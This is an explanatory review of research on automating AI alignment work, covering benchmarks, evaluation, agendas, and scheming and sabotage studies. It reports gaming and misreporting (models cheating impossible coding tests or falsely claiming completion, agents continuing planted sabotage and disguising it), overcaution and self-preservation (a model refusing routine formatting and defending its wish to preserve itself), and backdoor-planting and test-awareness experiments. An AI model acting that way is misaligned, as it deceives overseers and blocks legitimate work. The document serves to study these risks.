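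In the run that went best, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. The score was useless because the agents got top marks almost immediately. They then invented harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that did make the backdoor survive. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. The team attributes this to the agents having no more points to gain, which left them free to pursue what the researchers really wanted.

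This may be right, but two runs of one task can't establish it. The task also had an obvious next step, since anyone who wants a backdoor to survive attacks can try stronger attacks, while the blog post had no such step. Still, the comparison with Anthropic's results suggests that giving agents a score causes trouble mainly when the score is noisy or loosely connected to the purpose of the work.

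### What a good test suite needs

**Several different benchmarks.** When Chen and colleagues gave agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and minus 12% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. They then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but the average change was close to zero on the benchmarks it hadn't seen.

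**A test of helpfulness.** The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that didn't closed 29%. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but failed the helpfulness check, and the best method that passed got fewer than 22. Without the check, the researchers would have picked a less useful model and thought they had made far more progress.

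**Protection against luck.** If chance gives scores a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical submissions will score about three points too high on average. Scoring the leading methods again on fresh questions would remove most of this advantage. Larger tests also help. Chen and colleagues required at least 25 separately graded examples per benchmark, and the average was about 200.

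**The final test should give agents no feedback.** Agents that repeatedly get scores from a hidden test can still adapt to it, as they did in April and at Arcadia Impact. Telling agents about the final test may not change their behaviour, though. One reader of Arcadia Impact's case studies told Claude that its true goal was a hidden test and that the scores it could see were only a guide, but Claude still used the last 13 of its 20 submissions to try the same algorithm with different random seeds.

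**Screening benchmarks.** Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers. They checked that the official answers were correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They left out benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 90%, because there was too little left to improve. They treated scores below 5% as a warning sign, since the model might lack the ability to do the task.

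A test also must not look like a test, or a model may behave well only during the test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that reveals a test by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

### Whether AI can build the tests

People wouldn't need to prepare tests if agents could build good ones quickly. Li and colleagues tried this with a model from Meta, which they asked to create benchmarks for AI research agents. Working alone, it produced one that was far too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. A one-sentence instruction about what to measure made little difference in one of two cases. Detailed instructions and a selection of source material helped much more. They lowered Opus 5's score from 83 to 66 on a benchmark about whether authors' replies answer peer reviewers' criticisms.

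A question can be hard to answer because it is broken, so the team had an AI judge check each version. The judge caught problems such as answers that had leaked into files the tested model could read. Human advice also helped when the work got stuck. One benchmark became much harder after a person suggested longer tasks, complete source files and a better way of grading.

The study is small, with ten questions per benchmark and only one run without human help. In that run the agents also chose the subject, so the comparison isn't exact. But the results fit well with Arcadia Impact's backdoor run, where the agents knew their goal and could make the tests harder by themselves. Agents seem better at building a test than at deciding what is worth testing.

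Finished benchmarks go out of date as models improve, and public ones can end up in training data. A detailed description of what to measure, with good source material and examples of right and wrong grading, should last longer, and future agents could turn it into a test for the newest model. People should probably still build some complete tests now to find out what the descriptions leave out. They should also keep some of the material private for final tests.

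### Failures that have no benchmark

Agents can't work towards a benchmark score if there is no benchmark, and the most dangerous failures may be among those without one. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new for anyone to have built a test, while others were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing for.

Rare failures are hard to test for even when people know about them. In their week-long runs, Chen and colleagues examined each model in 548 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 1 in 180 chance of appearing in that sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 300,000 new conversations for each method the agents tried.

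Other failures take a long time to appear. An agent might behave well for an hour and start cutting corners on the third day of a project. The August experiment depended on half-hour training runs and quick tests, which let the agents try well over a hundred methods for most failures. If each test took three days, the agents could try very few. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

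They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, and checking its predictions against the records of earlier generations. They also propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This tool looks especially worth preparing because nobody has to guess the failure in advance. It would shorten the time between discovering a problem and putting agents to work on it, although someone would still have to discover the problem and check that the test measures it.

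## Research that is hard to check or may not carry over to stronger systems

Some alignment research can't be turned into tests that a computer scores. If someone argues that a new training method will make models deceptive, or that twenty experiments together show a model to be safe, other people have to decide whether to believe the argument. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of automating research depends largely on how people check it, and he sorts research into three kinds on that basis.

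Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how easy it is to evaluate. The easiest, which he calls "number go up", has a clear metric, such as the performance gap recovered (PGR) in the weak-to-strong experiment. Next is normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. A lot of alignment research is of this kind, such as the finding that training a model not to write down bad intentions taught it to hide them while it continued reward hacking. Carlsmith also counts mathematics and formal logic as normal science, because people are good at checking proofs. The last kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is the standard example. Conceptual research in alignment includes working out how an AI might cause a catastrophe, defining terms such as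 "agency" and planning the overall strategy.

The categories sort research by how it can be checked, so a new idea isn't necessarily conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could check its equations and test its predictions. A question can also change category, as questions about deceptive AI did once researchers had deceptive models to study.

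Proofs are less helpful than they might seem. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but to prove that a model never deceives its users, someone first has to define deception mathematically. Choosing that definition is conceptual work, and if the definition is bad, even a flawless proof could give people false confidence in the model.

### From checkable research to the rest

Carlsmith argues that people can use the checkable research to make the rest safe to automate:

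1. They can automate empirical alignment research, because they can check it.
2. They can then do an enormous amount of it.
3. Some of it will improve their methods for evaluating research and for predicting how AIs behave.
4. With those methods, they can trust AI to do conceptual research too.

The 2026 experiments support the first step for research with a metric. They are much weaker evidence about normal science, where researchers have to pick informative experiments and interpret the results, and Epoch AI found current models poor at that. Carlsmith is optimistic partly because people have long evaluated physics and biology well. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over, say, neuroscientists, since they can inspect or change any part of a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. And companies that want AI to cure cancer will have to solve many of the same evaluation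 problems. But Carlsmith notes that these companies may automate AI research first and reach biology only when their systems are much more capable and harder to trust.

The second step mostly takes computing power, which safety teams may not get. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got close to the share it was promised.

For the third step, Carlsmith suggests experiments in which the researchers already know the answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then test whether listening to two AIs debate helps people who missed the mistakes find them. They could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Techniques like debate, which use AI to help people judge work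 they couldn't judge alone, are called scalable oversight.

These experiments are feasible, and many could start now. But Carlsmith accepts that scalable oversight may not go very far. A large team of crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory, however well someone divided up the task. If oversight does fall short, people would have to rely more on evidence about the AI that did the research, such as how it behaves in a wide range of situations and what its internal workings suggest about its aims.

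The fourth step is the weakest. Researchers can train an AI on easy problems, see how it does on harder ones they can still check, and extrapolate to problems they can't check. They won't find out if the pattern breaks there. For example, an AI that has learned to please its judges would look the same as one that has learned to answer correctly, as long as the judges made no mistakes.

The plan also assumes that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without first making major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this and compares it to building an AI physicist, which someone could do without doing much physics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because experiments will show if the AI physicist is bad at physics, whereas people could accept bad conceptual alignment research for years. Carlsmith himself says that deciding whether the AI researcher is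 safe is partly a conceptual project.

### The worry that the decisive work stays undone

Suppose near-human-level AI speeds up alignment research tenfold. Agents run thousands of experiments, each new model scores better than the last, and companies publish longer safety reports. If the safety of superintelligence depends on solving a conceptual problem, all of this work might fail to address it. The people in charge would see a productive field with excellent results, and would have less reason to slow down than if the field had obviously failed.

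A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can ultimately measure their success by a company's revenue or the world's chip production, while alignment researchers depend on human judgement. Capabilities researchers can also recover from nearly any failure and try again. If capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, no amount of preparation would remove the risk, and society would need norms or laws to hold capabilities back. Carlsmith largely agreed.

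Simon Lermen said in a talk about the race to automate AI research that people will be able to read less and less of the work as thousands of increasingly intelligent agents produce more and more of it.

In a LessWrong discussion, another critic complained that supporters of automation were guessing wildly when they assumed that ordinary machine learning experiments make up most of the necessary work. If they were right, the critic asked, why not spend a billion dollars on such experiments now? The critic was also baffled that so many alignment researchers seemed to have given up on properly understanding how to build a limited, safe AGI, apparently because they expected AI to do the alignment work.

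The supporter in that discussion replied that there is no fixed list of necessary work. Many ordinary experiments could each make an AI less likely to deliberately mislead its testers, and a lot of them will be much easier once people have powerful AIs to experiment on. The supporter guessed that doing a huge amount of this work very well could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic thought such a large reduction was impossible because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. The supporter also admitted that the work isn't very easy to verify, and the critic answered that this should make people doubt whether AIs can do it under human control.

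The critic has the stronger argument about the 5%, since ten methods that share an assumption protect much less than ten independent ones. But the supporter can still be right that the experiments are worth doing, even without a tenfold reduction. Carlsmith notes that even failed experiments may produce evidence of danger that persuades people to stop. In response to a similar criticism elsewhere on LessWrong, a reader argued that if AI will speed up capabilities before safety by default, people should try to automate safety research sooner.

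Carlsmith adds that AI may not find conceptual research especially hard. He thinks leading models are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish. This is a reasonable point about producing the research, but it does less to answer the critics, who mainly doubt that people could tell whether the research was any good.

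So there is a strong case for people doing conceptual work now, while they still have time to argue about it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that even partial progress would give later AIs something to continue. People could also write down which conceptual questions remain open and what would count as an answer. That would make it harder for a company to present a year of rising scores as a solution to problems that nobody had worked on.

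### A forecast of what AI will speed up first

A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the order in which AI will make different areas of AI research ten times as fast. They rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The two factors with the most weight, 2.5 each, are the quality of feedback and whether progress depends more on labour than on computing power. The others are how much the work relies on engineering instead of new insights (1.5), how short the tasks are (1.0), the companies' economic incentives (0.5), how little harm a scheming AI could do (0.4) and how much training data exists (0.2).

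| Area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software for agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | Safety | 5.53 |
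| Pretraining methods | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, a gap of 1.24. If safety research had equally good feedback and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to about 0.06, because safety research's big advantage in needing less computing power roughly cancels out its disadvantages on all the remaining factors.

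The forecaster produced these rough numbers in about a week by combining personal judgements with ratings from three chatbots, and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights. For example, ignoring computing power would widen the gap to about 3.2. The model also leaves out human bottlenecks, how easily people can split up the work, and the possibility that one advance in AI speeds up everything at about the same time. It ranks pretraining last among the capabilities areas because experiments there need so much computing power, yet pretraining is where METR found the striking acceleration at OpenAI in 2026. If AI labour caused that acceleration, the forecast was too optimistic about safety keeping up.

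One commenter thought that capabilities research would have its own measurement problem, because once AIs can reliably do tasks that take a week, measuring further improvement means giving them even longer tasks and waiting for the results. Safety researchers rely more on indirect measures that take minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency research, which doesn't require measuring new abilities, and pretraining, which already has a good quick measure. The waiting might slow down other areas of capabilities research, though developers have a strong incentive to find quick measures there too.

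The forecaster recommends giving more safety problems a metric that researchers can improve. This follows from the model, and the experiments at Anthropic show how well it can work. But doing only this would lead toward the situation the critics describe. Better metrics would raise the average score without necessarily helping alignment theory, which needs the most help because it has the lowest score and the worst feedback.

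### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain how automated research could go badly wrong even if every AI involved means well. In the plan they examine, people and one generation of AI agents study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is safe to deploy. If the estimate is high enough, the new agents join the research and help assess their successors.

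Making the estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus, are easy to supervise because people are good at them. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people's judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, but alignment researchers may learn of a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous AI.

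One of these tasks is combining evidence. Imagine ten papers that each conclude a model is safe. If each had a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong together about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that makes all of them miss the danger. The chance of all ten being wrong is then at least 10%. The overall assessment could therefore be disastrously wrong even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct.

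Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of a model share the same blind spots, and there may be far too many papers for anyone to trace how they depend on each other. Eventually, some arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. Current models already sometimes misrepresent their work when they can't complete a task. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch this behavior because they know the tasks are impossible.

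The paper gives good reasons to expect such errors but doesn't measure how common they are. Some of the problems look easier to reduce than others. Using models from several companies would make the errors less similar, though perhaps not by much if the companies train on the same internet data and copy each other's methods.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither works yet. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that they generalise. For example, an agent might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests to get better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could learn the wrong thing. The other is scalable oversight, such as debate, which can break a claim into parts that a person can judge. But debate normally relies on the parts fitting back together like steps in a logical argument, and nobody has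 a good method for combining dozens of uncertain judgements that depend on each other.

Researchers can start work on this now with problems where someone knows the answer. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also test methods on tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. An agent could also replace a huge collection of papers with a few new studies that capture its main lessons. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its predictions would be better if the studies captured those lessons well.

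Bowkis and colleagues also want to give agents the records of a finished research project, including its notes and code, and see how well the agents continue it. This test works only if the agents haven't learned the outcome in training, so safety organisations could save complete records of current projects and keep some of them private. AI can't easily recreate these records later, because published papers leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas that the records need to include.

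### Scheming and sabotage

A scheming AI, which pretends to share its overseers' goals while working against them, could sabotage the plan. Carlsmith points out that reviewers in ordinary science rarely have to worry about this. Physicists have a good record of finding errors, but they have hardly ever dealt with many colleagues who wanted physics to fail. A schemer could also do honest but mediocre work and withhold its best ideas, and reviewing that work more carefully wouldn't reveal what was missing.

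Some people also worry that alignment research is an unusually dangerous job to give an AI, because it involves subjects such as human psychology and computer security. Carlsmith replies that the training data of leading models already covers these subjects, so the additional risk seems worth taking.

Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do this research may well not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If they are schemers, people might detect and fix the problem. As a last resort, people could try to get useful research from AIs they know are scheming, though he says this idea should scare us. It would be least dangerous for research that people can check thoroughly, and conceptual research would be about the worst thing to ask for.

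*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether current models sabotage safety research. The study used a modified version of Petri to simulate a coding assistant working inside Anthropic, and gave four models research tasks that they could quietly do badly. The tasks varied in purpose, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor. In some tasks, the model doing the work was also the one being changed. Some tasks had a simulated user, while in others the model worked alone.

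An AI grader flagged a few attempts at sabotage, but all of those in the sample the researchers read were false alarms. Open refusal was much more common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently declined to help, sometimes arguing that a model's wish to preserve itself was legitimate, or that an AI shouldn't help train itself without human approval. Removing the threat to the model itself made no overall difference. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the researchers' own study because the study involved research on deception. Refusals like these can delay research, but researchers can at least see them.

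In its next round, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI used 297 scenarios and newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Again no model started to sabotage the research on its own, and those two models almost never refused. The institute also added a test in which the model takes over a task after another AI has begun to sabotage it, which could happen in a company where several models work on the same project. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier AI had reasoned about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why the rates differ.

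These results are reassuring about ordinary, unprovoked sabotage by the models tested, but they can't rule out rarer sabotage. A model that behaves well in 297 independent scenarios could still have a sabotage rate of about 1%, and a clever scheming model would wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. The models might also have behaved well because they suspected a test. In the first study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering. In the second, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to.

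Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic would notice a model that was sabotaging it. A person working with an AI auditor correctly identified three models that the company had trained to do this, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so this is evidence about catching models that don't hide their sabotage well.

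In a more worrying incident, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during a later UK cybersecurity test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One of the developers rejected its malicious code. The institute warned that the design of its test had encouraged the behaviour, so the incident is poor evidence of what the model would do in a research job.

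These tests probably need realism more than anything else. Souly and colleagues made their simulation more convincing by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant, Claude Code. They then compared the simulated sessions with records of their own staff using Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise because the stakes were so high. Companies could help by saving records of real safety research done with AI, including sensitive work, for testers to imitate.

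### Whether lessons carry over to far stronger systems

All these methods could work on near-human-level AI and then fail on superintelligence. Current models are fairly easy to catch misbehaving, partly because they often write down what they intend to do. Bowkis and colleagues worry that methods relying on this may stop working beyond human level. They also describe how a large amount of evidence could be lost at once. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable.

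The change could be much larger than one new ability. When AIs do the research, they might make decades of progress in a few years and build systems so differently that experience with today's models would be little help in understanding them. Byrnes already expects that superintelligence won't be a language model. A far superhuman AI might also act in ways that people couldn't understand even after a long investigation.

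A more extreme argument is that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, because it could take over as soon as it exists. Carlsmith replies that containing one should be much easier if people only study its internal workings and don't use it for anything. Others argue that aligning a superintelligence requires an extremely deep understanding of minds and values, which experiments can't provide. Carlsmith agrees that the understanding must be extremely deep, but points out that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through research they could test. That is a fair answer to the view that deep understanding has to come from philosophy. But rocket engineers learned a great deal from rockets that exploded, and people may not get to learn from a superintelligence's failures in the same way.

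The best counterargument is that no lesson has to carry over very far at once. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably need only modest changes for the next, and the AIs can help make them. People could also keep supervising after the AIs surpass them at the research. There is a little evidence that such small steps work. The agents' fixes in Anthropic's August experiment held up on somewhat larger models, and Sonnet 5 improved the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. However, the idea from the April experiment failed on a production model.

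A long chain of small steps can still be risky. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be only about 60%. An undetected schemer could make the risk worse, because it would help assess all its successors. The risk also depends on developers keeping the steps small, and a company in a race might skip several.

How people should prepare depends partly on whether they expect lessons from weaker models to carry over to stronger ones. If they do, they should build tests and tools that work on each new model, and should want developers to release models in small steps. If they don't, they'll think more experiments on weak models won't help much, so they should put more effort into theory and into agreements that would let governments stop development before superintelligence.

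People on both sides could agree to measure how well lessons carry over to stronger models. Before a new model is ready, researchers could write down which of their methods they predict will still work on it, and how well, then check. Developers would have to keep older models available for comparison. Past successes wouldn't prove that the next prediction will hold, particularly if the next model is a new kind of system. But if predictions began to fail while the models were still weak enough to correct, people would have a reason to slow down.

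## Research agendas and project proposals written in advance

People can decide what automated research should be about before AI can do it. One way is to write a research agenda, which sets out the questions in a line of research, why they matter, what researchers have tried and which questions depend on others. An agenda could cover how to supervise AI systems smarter than people, for example. A project proposal is much narrower. It specifies the method, the data, the experiments and what would count as success, so that someone can carry it out without knowing the rest of the agenda.

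The 28 researchers in the August study by Chen and colleagues wrote proposals of this kind. The best one on deception starts from the idea that a small model lies under pressure even when it knows the truth. The plan is to ask the model roughly 1,000 science questions, several times each, and keep the facts it reliably gets right. The model is then trained to give the same answers to those questions under pressure, such as an incentive to answer falsely. In some examples the pressure favours the true answer, so that the model doesn't simply learn to contradict people. The proposal also includes a fallback in case the training damages other abilities. An agent could start work on the proposal straight away.

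### Writing proposals instead of carrying them out

Hobbhahn recommends building up a large stock of project proposals for future AI systems. Once projects take very few resources to run, choosing the right one matters much more. In fields where AI is likely to help a great deal, Hobbhahn thinks it might make sense for researchers to spend a meaningful part of their time writing proposals they don't carry out.

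Writing proposals in advance suits research that can be done in parallel. If there are forty proposals for separate experiments, AI agents can start all the experiments on the same day, and if one fails, the rest are still useful. But suppose a project has four steps, and each step has three possible results that call for different next steps. To prepare for every possibility, someone would have to write 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 proposals, and the agents would use only four of them. For sequential research, it makes more sense to write one proposal for the first step and an agenda that explains how to choose each later step.

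An agenda can also set the order of work. Hobbhahn points out that arguments for a model's safety usually rest on a stack of assumptions, and would automate work on the earliest ones first. For example, there is little point in running a thousand tests for sabotage if nobody has checked whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

Hobbhahn thinks AI systems as good as the top human researchers will probably make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can, as soon as it arrives, help make the next one safer.

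### The value of an unfinished agenda

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends work that its human researchers have no hope of finishing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will have to choose which lines of research the automated researchers pursue.
2. People can choose only among lines of research that they understand well enough to describe. Otherwise they have to rely on the AI's judgement.
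3. Even very incomplete human research adds to what people can describe.
4. So it gives them more say over what the AI works on, even if they would have needed decades to finish it themselves.

The essay's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals and make decisions, which has few short-term uses. The argument holds even if AI progress is fast, as long as there is a period of near-human-level AI. One reader added that working out the boundaries of a new field is among the longest projects researchers undertake. If AI masters short tasks before long ones, it will be late in learning to do this.

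Other readers were less convinced. One accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make this research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into monitoring or policy. This reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another pointed out that agents will only pursue an agenda if the people running them want them to, so its supporters need to win over company leaders. A third replied that outsiders can use publicly available models to pursue their own agendas. They can today, but they may later lose access to the best models, as Cotra fears.

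A more serious objection is that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. Chen and colleagues found that agents tend to follow the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from a 2023 paper. On two other failures, the agents did switch when another approach scored better. In a field like agent foundations, they would have no score they could use to detect that the agenda was wrong.

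The essay is most convincing about control. If an AI chooses its own research, people have to trust its choice of subject as well as its results. A scheming AI could do excellent work on questions that don't threaten it and quietly neglect the others. A rough list of questions people consider important would make the neglect easier to spot, so the list would be useful even if an honest AI would have chosen just as well without it.

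### How developed an agenda has to be

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent chooses a research question and writes a paper about it. Fujimura ran the system 13 times while developing it, and the agent tended to consider very different questions when the sentence or two describing the research area changed. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that even a very short agenda could redirect a lot of AI labour.

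Redirecting agents is easier than improving their ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in the same four areas of computer science in 2026. In one comparison, agents that chose their own topics covered 36 different kinds of task, agents with an assigned topic covered 125, and the human papers covered 200. But assigning topics barely brought the proposals closer to the ideas in the human papers. On average, the agents' proposals matched the human papers' ideas at only 18% of the rate at which the human papers matched one another's.

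The agents agreed with people much more often about what to study than about how to study it, partly because human papers also share problems more often than methods. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement fell even relative to the human rate as the details became more specific. On assigned topics in automated research, it reached about 18% of the human rate for problems and 3% for research plans. Llama 4 Scout stayed at about a third of the human rate throughout.

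An AI-generated idea that no human paper shares could be a good one that people missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart had the lowest expected success, 26 points below the papers. The comparison somewhat favors the papers, because human ideas that fail often never become papers. None of the six models tested was among the strongest available in late 2026.

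Two other studies found that AI agents make different choices from human researchers. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents that had the same research idea as the human researchers chose different experimental set-ups, baselines and evaluation methods. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of their field the following year, while human papers building on the same work covered 36.5%.

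If agents go wrong mainly in the details, a useful agenda would need a lot of detail, including which experiments to run and what to compare them with. But the goal of alignment research is not to agree with human researchers, and an agent that can test its ideas may not need their advice about methods. The two experiments at Anthropic are better evidence about whether agents need that advice.

### Starting directions in the two Anthropic experiments

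In the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent got a different starting direction, which Anthropic describes as intentionally ambiguous. For example, one agent was to use interpretability tools, and another was to think about giving some training data more weight. The other team got no directions, and its agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

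Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were similar, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents that committed to them wasted computing power that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. This finding is preliminary, and because the ideas came from an AI, it doesn't show that human proposals would do as badly.

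In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested human proposals by comparing 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

Chen and colleagues also tested, on jailbreaks, whether human ideas help more when each agent gets a different one, as in April. They ran three types of team seven times each: one with no human idea, one with the same idea for all five agents, and one with five different ideas. The differences were again within the margin of error, and the teams without a human idea finished highest. The five ideas did broaden the search at first, roughly as if the agents were dividing their efforts equally among 3.7 families of methods instead of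 2.8. This advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run all three types of team were concentrating on little more than one family.

**Why the results differ.** The April directions were vague and kept nine agents on different approaches, whereas the August ideas were specific and the agents were free to converge again. The August agents also had a better starting point without human ideas, because before each run other agents wrote a survey of earlier research, with instructions for reproducing each method, that every team could read. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they tested only whether a person should choose the starting idea, not whether human ideas help at all. In a single sycophancy run without the survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method had the same core mechanism,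 so the agents may have been able to find the good human ideas in the literature.

The August result is also better supported, because it comes from 60 runs, while the April comparison had only one team of each kind. But another part of the August study suggests that pushing agents away from their habits can still help. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an AI judge rejected any method it didn't rate as surprising enough. These searches did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

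A large stock of detailed methods doesn't look very useful for problems that a computer can score. Hobbhahn's advice makes more sense for agents that can carry out a project but can't come up with a good one, and on these problems agents can now largely do both. A short list of different directions takes an afternoon to write and might help more.

### The choice of problem

In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and how to measure success. So the results don't show whether agents would choose the right problem by themselves, which is where an agenda could matter most.

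*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that choosing a problem is a different kind of task from solving one. A battery researcher, for example, has to judge which obstacle is holding the field back most and whether a laboratory could test the AI's suggestions. AI can also make this judgement worse, because it works best with numerical scores and so draws researchers towards problems they can measure. In safety research, that could mean people keep improving results on jailbreak benchmarks while nobody studies how a model behaves over a month-long project.

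Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to set the main research directions in the early stages of automation, but this still leaves many smaller choices to the agents. Even an agent that only has to search for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret the results. An agenda that explains why the question matters would help the agent make these choices and help people judge them afterwards.

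A better test of agendas would use an open safety problem with no agreed way to score solutions. Some teams of agents would get one sentence about the problem, some a page, and some a full agenda with a history of failed attempts. Experts would judge the results without knowing which team produced them. This test would be slow and expensive, but it could show how much of an agenda is worth writing.

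### Postponing projects that need a lot of engineering

A proposal can also let researchers put off a project until AI makes it faster to do. One group of safety researchers gives the example of a team with ten small projects and one big one that is mostly engineering. The big project would take seven months now. The team could instead write a proposal for it, spend six months on the small projects, and then finish the big one in two months with better agents. It would have all eleven results after eight months, and the big one would be done only a month later than if the team had started with it.

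The plan depends on the agents improving in time. If they don't, the big project still takes seven months and finishes after 13 months, six months late. With an even chance of either outcome, the expected delay is three and a half months. The team might accept this for a result that nobody urgently needs, but the risk would not be worth taking for software that twenty other researchers are waiting to use. The group makes an exception for such projects and gives the example of ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for experiments on controlling untrusted AI.

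The benefit is also a little smaller than it looks. Doing the big project first and then the small ones would take 13 months by hand, but the better agents would probably speed up some of the small projects too.

Before postponing a project, a team should try a small version of it. Wen and colleagues' experience with ideas that only sounded good suggests that an untested proposal may contain a basic mistake. A week of experiments could reveal the mistake while the people who understand the project are still around to fix it.

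### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

Some agendas go out of date before AI can take them over. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into meaningful parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

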